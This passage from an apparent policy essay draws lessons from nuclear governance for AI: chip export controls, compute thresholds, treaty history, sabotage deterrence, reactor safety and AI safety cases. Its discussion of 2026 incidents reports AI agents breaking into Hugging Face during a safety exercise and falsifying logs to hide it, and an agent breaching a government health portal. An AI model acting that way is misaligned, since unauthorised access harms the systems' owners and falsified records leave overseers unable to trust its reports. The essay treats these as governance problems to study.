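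The number of chips needed varies about eightfold across the table. California's threshold would not cover the run in any row, and the European one would not cover it in the last two. Faster chips would reduce the number needed further.

The table may exaggerate the danger from small groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain in efficiency appears only when developers train at large scale, so someone with a few hundred chips may have gained much less than the average suggests. In addition, the estimates by Ho and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to whether it can do something dangerous.

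A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As developers spend more on compute, a threshold that once covered only a handful of the largest models will start to cover routine ones. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate models that fall below it, which gives some protection against efficiency gains. A compute threshold can be badly wrong after two years, whereas the figures for uranium have lasted more than 40 because the physics of a bomb does not change.

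Efficiency gains do less damage to inspections of declared sites. Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see six chips at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip, because the chance that all six are present is 0.68^6, or about 10%. If only 3,600 are missing, the inspector has to ask for 63 for the same chance, which is still an afternoon's work. Undeclared sites are the greater problem, as they were in Iraq.

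### Export controls in late 2026

The largest effort to control chips is American export policy, which relies on licences and has no international inspectors. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. By autumn 2026 exporters needed a licence to send them to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. These rules left a gap with no close nuclear counterpart, since a Chinese company could rent chips in a foreign data centre, train a model there and download the weights without any chip entering China.

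The gap appears to be large. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to close it. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters will need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies from China and other restricted countries computing power above a threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. The department scheduled the rule to take effect on 19 November and formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme from January 2025 that no administration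 had enforced.

According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. This looks strict, because at the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. But after two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, the same chips could reach the same capability in about 14 months.

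The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule followed reports that the department's officials had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents out chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, also diverted chips to China itself.

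A former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, claimed in November that four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not ship to China. If he is right, the controls have failed to keep restricted chips from the developers whose access matters most. His claim alone doesn't establish how many chips got through, or how much further ahead those developers would be if they could buy chips freely.

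### Which enabling conditions hold for AI

Nuclear safeguards depend on four properties of fissile material: nobody can build a weapon without it, inspectors can detect it, nobody can copy it, and the amount needed for a weapon stays roughly constant.

Chips meet the first condition for now, at least for training the most capable models. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no ingredient comparable to plutonium, citing smuggling and the likelihood that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make advanced chips themselves. Controls can still limit access to chips even if some are smuggled. Chinese chip production is a stronger objection, and export controls make it more likely by giving China a reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little compute.

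Chips are harder to detect than fissile material. They emit no radiation, so customs officers can't find them with radiation detectors, and Afina and Lewis are right that AI has nothing like the tiny traces that expose nuclear work. Power use does reveal a large data centre. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 32,000 chips draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. But 3,600 chips draw only about 5 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary industrial sites.

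The most serious failure of the analogy is that model weights can be copied. Sastry and colleagues note that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the fissile material. A person who downloads model weights avoids the cost of training. Some developers publish their weights, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that these open-weight models trailed the best private ones by about three months on average. If that lag persists, chip controls can keep a dangerous capability out of public hands for only a few months after it first appears, unless the developers of open-weight models also depend on controlled chips or agree to withhold the weights.

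Defenders of chip controls can reply that using a model also takes compute. How much this helps depends on the number of users. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion active weights needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. A chip delivering 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second could produce about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 40 users at 50 tokens a second each. Serving a million users at once would take about 25,000 chips. Memory limits would raise the number of chips needed in practice, but a million users would still need far more than one user. Chip controls can therefore restrict how widely a hostile state uses a copied model in its economy or army, and perhaps how many copies of itself an AI agent could run, but they would hardly hinder one person who wants help with a single attack.

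Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and software to weaken chip controls over time, and they want governments to use the delay to build defences against dangerous AI. AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear model but also accepts that export controls can delay dangerous AI. The disagreement is mostly about whether the delay justifies the drawbacks, which include lost sales, intrusive monitoring and more power for whoever controls the chips.

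AI Frontiers points out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. This difference helps defenders of chip controls, perhaps more than the critics intend. Nuclear safeguards therefore have to catch every diversion large enough for a bomb, but a leaky chip control that leaves a rival with half the compute it wanted may still achieve much of its purpose. This argument works for competition between states, where quantity matters, but not where a single copy of a model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

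Governments can apply the nuclear rule of controlling scarce inputs to AI chips, but they should treat it as a way to gain time rather than a lasting barrier. They can count and license chips to notice large training projects and slow some of them. They would have to revise compute thresholds every year, cover rented chips as well as exported ones, and make developers guard the weights of dangerous models as closely as a state guards plutonium. If the compute needed for a given capability began to fall tenfold a year, the run in the example would need only about 320 chips after two years, and the rule would fail. If efficiency gains stalled and the most dangerous weights stayed secret, chip controls could last much longer and work more like nuclear controls.

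## Getting rival states to agree, from the Baruch Plan to AI talks

A government can restrict its own chip exports unilaterally, but it needs a rival's agreement to inspect the rival's data centres or stop it from making chips. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on international control of nuclear technology in 1946, then agreed on a much narrower treaty in 1968. Many proposals for international agreements on AI borrow from one of these attempts.

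### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and expected other countries to build their own eventually. In March the State Department published a plan to prevent this, the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, helped write it. The report concluded that inspections would not be enough. As long as states ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, an inspector would have to judge whether the operators secretly intended to make a weapon.

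The drafters therefore wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and to run every plant that could produce bomb material. States could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes. Inspection would be much easier, because any national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and would still have plants on their own territory.

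According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement under this scheme relied on openness and cooperation, not on immediate punishment. President Truman then chose a financier, Bernard Baruch, to present a version to the United Nations. Baruch made it harsher, calling for swift punishment of violators and for the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, quoted in Williams (2005), he called the decision "a choice between the quick and the dead". The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan five days later.

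| Question | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls mines and plants? | An international authority | Each state |
| What comes first? | International controls, in stages | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | Once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Can a great power veto punishment? | No | Yes |

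The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls what the Soviet Union would have received in return a "pinky promise". Even if the United States had kept the promise, its engineers would still have known how to build a bomb, and Soviet engineers would not. According to Hatz's summary of the RAND report *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders refused because they saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

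Dean Acheson, for whom the original report was named, later wrote that Baruch's punishment clauses added nothing to the treaty and were almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse. His argument was good, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. But dropping the clauses might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the two sides would still have had to settle who went first. The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

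In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that a radical scheme can win broad support when people fear for their survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". As Hatz reports, they blame the Baruch Plan's failure on the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. They also warn that this is a single case. It shows that American officials who sincerely wanted control could support the same proposal as others who expected the Soviets to refuse it, but it can't show whether a fairer plan would have succeeded.

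An AI proposal could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the United States proposed that all countries stop training more capable models and open their data centres to inspectors, and promised to hand its best models to an international body once the inspections worked. China would have to give up its chance of catching up first. The United States would keep its existing models until the handover, and its engineers would keep their knowledge afterwards. Chinese leaders could reject such an offer even if they were as worried about AI as the Americans who wrote it.

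### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only then, because neither side asked the other to accept inferiority and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, according to Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation*, and produced the treaty in 1968. States that already had nuclear weapons agreed not to help others get them. The other members gave up the right to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

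The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967, and all five still have them. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign. Pakistan didn't sign either, and both later built bombs. Hatz notes that proposals for a club of technologically advanced states to control AI face the same objection. The objection is serious, although nearly every other country signed the treaty. Many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one either.

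The treaty is also weaker evidence than it seems that the United States and China could agree on AI, because the superpowers were mainly restricting other countries. *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case of major powers holding back from a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. For instance, the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but it already had nuclear ones. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute that would make it as easy to give up.

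Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar treaty on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see benefits in mutual restraint. If that means waiting until each side has AI that could devastate the other, the wait could be catastrophic. The superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, before they had agreed on much. With AI, rival states may have a less dangerous route to a shared interest, because a country can be harmed by its own systems, while Soviet leaders had little reason to fear that their bombs would act on their own.

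### An agency, a club and a treaty for AI

The most familiar proposal is an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested one in 2023. CIRSD, an international relations think tank, lists the AI critic Gary Marcus among the idea's other supporters and several nuclear experts among its opponents. Besides the difficulty of inspecting software, Hatz records doubts about whether such an agency could enforce its rules and whether any institution could keep up with AI. The IAEA's history also suggests that creating an agency does not produce the political agreement it needs to become important. The IAEA opened in 1957 with limited powers, and its inspectors got their largest task from the treaty 11 years later.

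Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that a nuclear-style system might suit AI if it poses serious and widespread risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The largest training runs currently meet these conditions, but a downloaded model does not. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model.

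O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes a club of states that withholds chips from outsiders. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Membership is more attractive to outsiders that need the chips more. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, because China was developing its own. Bessent thought China was many years behind. If he is right, the offer of chips is still valuable, but it will lose value as China catches up, so the United States would do better to make it early.

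Emery-Xu and colleagues propose "NPT+", which would limit how many states have the most advanced AI, set rules for how those states use it and share the benefits with the rest. They regard it as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. It would require less intrusive monitoring than a limit on what the leading powers may develop, but it would do little to restrain the race between those powers. Their more ambitious alternative is an international monopoly, which revives the idea behind the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. A monopoly would end the race if states accepted it, but their failure to agree on one for nuclear technology in 1946 is the main evidence that they wouldn't.

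China has a competing plan. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to NIPP, an American think tank critical of Beijing. Each power would presumably consider its own design fairer, so an agreement between them may have to start with tasks that need no new institution.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't require a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They adapted it from mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. Their argument has four main premises.

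1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could overpower its rivals. If it lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.
2. Rivals can tell when such a project is getting close.
3. Rivals can disable it, for example by hacking a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres.
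4. Each state expects this and so doesn't try to win the race outright.

James Fearon, a political scientist, gives a reason to doubt the first premise. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that highly capable AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's AI, and so less reason to attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a superintelligence might find ways to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces, and nobody can yet settle the disagreement. Even if Fearon is right, his argument applies only to the danger of conquest, because nuclear retaliation would not deter an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

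In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, focused on the second premise. He argued that states need to draw the line earlier, at something they can observe, because a rival might recognise the critical stage of a project too late to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that governments can learn a great deal about AI projects through spying and that deterrence can tolerate some uncertainty about where the line is. Uncertainty makes a cautious government more careful, but it also makes a nervous one more likely to attack a project that was never close to the line.

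Three analysts at RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questioned MAIM's comparison with mutual assured destruction and whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Under nuclear deterrence, a state complies by not attacking, and nothing happens if it does, whereas MAIM requires a state to be willing to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that their argument doesn't depend on a close match with nuclear deterrence. That is fair, but then the success of nuclear deterrence is no longer much evidence that MAIM would work.

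Suppose a government believes that a rival's project has a 30% chance of destroying the government's own country, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing this. Sabotage then removes 15 percentage points of risk, so it makes sense only if the chance that it starts an equally disastrous war is below 15%. If Fearon is right and the original danger is only 5%, sabotage removes 2.5 points, and any chance of war above 2.5% outweighs the benefit.

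Hatz's review includes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The idea borrows from deterrence, as MAIM does, but the more credible the threat of retaliation is, the more likely sabotage is to lead to war, and the less MAIM can restrain anyone. Governments may still sabotage each other's projects, whatever strategists recommend. But MAIM won't make them stop racing unless they can see each other's projects clearly and have agreed what would provoke an attack. States that had agreed on that much might be able to negotiate a limit instead.

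### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China took a smaller first step by announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They could not agree on the dialogue's name. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments planned the next exchange for November.

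Bessent said in a November speech that he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls again. Trump announced afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but there were no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

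Bessent described a more specific understanding, that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that commitment to other military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. They also haven't explained which operations count as major.

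The incident channel is easier to put into practice. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one government might alert the other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

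The nuclear precedent for this is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither had to give up any weapons, and neither had to trust the other's intentions, because each wanted to receive such warnings and to avoid retaliation for an accident. They had opened a direct communications line in 1963, and in 1972 they signed their first treaty limiting their own strategic weapons. This doesn't prove that the smaller agreements led to the treaty, but they were possible earlier.

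AI companies face a similar problem over who goes first. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. A company can admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but if it slows down alone it may fall behind. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

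On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so it gives American negotiators little to offer China. Chinese officials have no reason to accept binding limits in exchange for promises that American companies are free to break.

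### Which enabling conditions hold for AI

Rival states can agree that a technology is dangerous without agreeing to control it. Soviet leaders in 1946 understood that atomic bombs were dangerous, and wanted them for that reason. Agreement becomes easier when each government also fears what its own technology might do. Trump's remark in November that AI "may be too super", and Xi's emphasis on human control, suggest that both leaders have some fear of this kind, though it has not stopped them from competing. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that the long period of uncertainty before highly capable AI arrives makes miscalculation more likely, and better information about each other's incidents might reduce that risk.

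Governments largely lack control of advanced AI. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so it could have handed them over. Today private companies own the leading American models. This is an obstacle to a treaty, but governments can overcome it by passing laws that bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention already subjects private chemical plants to international inspection.

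Many writers also think that AI lacks an event like Hiroshima. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments try to control them. VOA describes two incidents from 2026 that were far less terrible but hard to ignore. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The incident channel followed within months of the first incident, so a modest agreement doesn't seem to require a disaster like Hiroshima. Hiroshima itself led to more ambitious proposals but no agreement, so such a disaster doesn't seem to be enough to secure a large one.

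There was no clear line between peaceful and dangerous use in 1946 either. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with other forms of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. Manhattan Project scientists soon had to clarify that this would delay a bomb-maker but not provide complete protection. Röhrlich points out that negotiators worked out the nuclear line over decades, which gives some hope for AI. Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, recommends technical changes to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. For now, a line drawn at agents breaking into foreign computers is much clearer than one drawn at "major" military actions or at models that are too capable.

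The Baruch Plan's rule, that rivals should hand a dangerous technology to an international authority, fails for AI at present because the leader would keep its advantage while the others gave up theirs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain could work for AI if the leading powers also accepted limits on their own AI and wrote them into laws that bind their companies. The practice of warning a rival about accidents needs only the legal change, in this case a requirement that companies report incidents. A larger agreement would become more plausible if both governments imposed that requirement and then warned each other of incidents, but even this modest practice would be in doubt if either concealed a serious incident that crossed the border.

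## Proving safety before the first test, from bombs and reactors to AI training

Governments can warn each other about an accident only after it happens, so if the first test of a technology could be catastrophic, someone has to show beforehand that the test is safe. American scientists made two such predictions about fusion bombs, one correct and the other wrong by a factor of two and a half.

### Two predictions about fusion bombs

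Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In a hot enough explosion, nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse and release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. In August 1946, before anyone had tested a fusion bomb, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a calculation at Los Alamos showing that the reaction would not spread.

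*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) treats this report as part of the decision to test the first atomic bomb. But that test took place in July 1945, so the scientists must have relied on earlier work. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater then, because their conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

A fire of this kind can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The air loses energy mainly through radiation that electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that two nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, was lowest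 at over 100 billion degrees, where it was about 1.6. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could heat the air that much.

The report ended less confidently. It left open the possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons. That result is more reassuring than a simple "no" because it shows how far real conditions are from those needed for ignition.

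The second prediction concerned Castle Bravo, a fusion bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in 1954. As Nielsen recounts, its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. They expected one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and the other, lithium-7, to do nothing. But under the bomb's intense burst of neutrons, lithium-7 produced tritium too. The first full-scale fusion device, which the United States tested in 1952, did not reveal this reaction because it used liquid deuterium as fuel instead of lithium. Fallout from Castle Bravo exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

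The ignition study calculated whether the worst plausible case would be dangerous, so its conclusion could be right even if many details were wrong. The Bravo forecast was a best estimate, which left no margin for a missing reaction. A worst-case calculation can also fail if it omits something. An omission that multiplied the energy gained by 2.5, as in Bravo, would have exceeded the ignition study's safety factor of 1.6. The ignition argument was sound partly because it didn't depend on that factor alone. No planned bomb could reach the dangerous temperature, and a further loss of energy to light would have quenched the reaction anyway.

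Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the chance that an argument is mistaken can matter more than the risk it calculates. The total risk is the average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster is one in 100 when there is a mistake, the total risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Asking a second team to look for reactions the calculation left out could therefore achieve far more than refining the calculation further.

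### Safety standards for warheads

Weapon designers later adopted rules that are easier to check than a forecast. In a fission warhead, chemical explosive surrounds a plutonium core and must squeeze it evenly to start a large chain reaction. A fire or a plane crash would probably set off the explosive at a single point, which squeezes the core unevenly. Under the American standard of 1968, if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Engineers call a warhead that meets this standard "one-point safe".

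This standard specifies what triggers the accident, how much harm counts as failure and how likely failure may be. Two crashes of American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs soon tested it, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The chemical explosive in six of the bombs detonated, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. Six successes are weak statistical evidence, since even a design that failed one time in three would have about a 9% chance of going through six such detonations without a nuclear explosion. Confidence in the one-in-a-million figure comes from experiments and a detailed understanding of how the core behaves.

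Permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, guard against unauthorised people, not accidents. The probability of unauthorised use is much harder to estimate than that of an accident, because it depends on how clever and determined the person is. Hatz notes that researchers have discussed "Permissive Action Links for AI". A company can put something like a lock on a model that runs on its own servers, but a lock on published weights would not last.

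### Layered barriers in reactors

A reactor contains enough radioactive material to cause a disaster, so its designers put several barriers around the material, an approach called defence in depth. The fuel is a ceramic that traps most of the radioactive products. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water, and in most designs a concrete building surrounds everything. Emergency cooling systems protect these barriers, and evacuation plans protect people if the barriers fail.

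Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how well this works. They start with an event such as a broken pipe and draw a tree of what could happen next, including whether the emergency pump starts and whether the backup pump does. Records from many plants show how often each kind of part fails. The engineers multiply the probabilities along each branch and add up the results for the branches that end in damage to the reactor's core. American regulators use a benchmark of no more than one such accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a limit ten times stricter for an early, large release of radioactivity.

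Multiplying the barriers' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose two barriers each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that defeats both. Shared causes make both fail once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.01). The other failures coincide only about once in 12,000 times (0.009 × 0.009), so both fail about once in 930 times overall.

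| Number of barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A third barrier barely helps in the last column, and no number of extra barriers with the same weakness would bring the chance of them all failing together below one in 1,000. Making the original two barriers more different helps more. If they shared only one in 100 of their failures, they would fail together about once in 5,000 times.

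Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it has caused some of the worst nuclear accidents. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables. Cables for several safety systems ran close together, so the fire disabled many of them. The operators still kept the core cool. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three cores melted.

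The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had three major accidents that melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The American benchmark would allow two in that time. The difference could be due to chance, and many of the reactors predate the benchmark, so the methods for estimating risk seem to be roughly accurate.

Risk assessments may be more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the odds of an accident. The first full assessment, led by the American engineer Norman Rasmussen, appeared in 1975 and estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers found in 1978 that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and regulators withdrew their support for its summary. But Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, and the two together led to the Three Mile Island accident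 in 1979.

### Safety cases for AI

The equivalent document for AI would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This matters because a model can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal exercise.

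*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) draws directly on nuclear regulation. It proposes that a regulator set limits on risk and that the developer prove it stays within them. The developer's evidence could include the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. Most importantly, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, just as the operator of a reactor has to show that it is safe before switching it on. Under most current rules, a regulator has to find a danger before it can stop a project.

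A related paper, *Safety Cases* (2024) by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, sorts the possible arguments into four types:

- the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe
- outside controls would stop it from causing one
- it would behave well even if it could cause one
- an AI adviser that has earned people's trust judges it to be safe

Developers have relied mostly on the argument that their models aren't capable of causing serious harm, which is the easiest safety argument to test. But it stops working when models become capable enough. In August 2026 OpenAI said that one of its models, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, so OpenAI needed other arguments. Britain's AI Security Institute has planned research sketching safety cases for models more advanced than today's, focusing on loss of control.

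Numerical limits on the risk itself are harder to apply. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of a limit on how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They think such limits are better in principle, but they recommend that companies base decisions mainly on what a model can do, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework lacked a rigorous justification for its numbers. A figure such as one in a million is meaningful for a warhead because experiments support it, but without that support it only makes a guess look precise.

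Testing can provide some of the missing evidence, and running an AI model a million times is much cheaper than crashing one bomber. By a standard statistical rule, three million tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in a million tries. This holds only if the tests resemble real use, and few developers could make three million realistic tests of a long task. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, Clymer warns of problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. If a model misbehaves once in a million tasks, 100,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing it, but it would misbehave about 50 times a day if people gave it 50 million tasks daily.

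The same discussion includes the objection that asking people to argue for safety encourages them to reason towards the answer they want. This happened with a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying a second team to write the strongest case that the system is unsafe, and by publishing both cases.

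### OpenAI's training rules in late 2026

Most leading developers have some kind of safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models acceptable, and traces the first to a pilot in September 2023. Some now exist partly to satisfy the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by California and European Union rules, mainly after their release.

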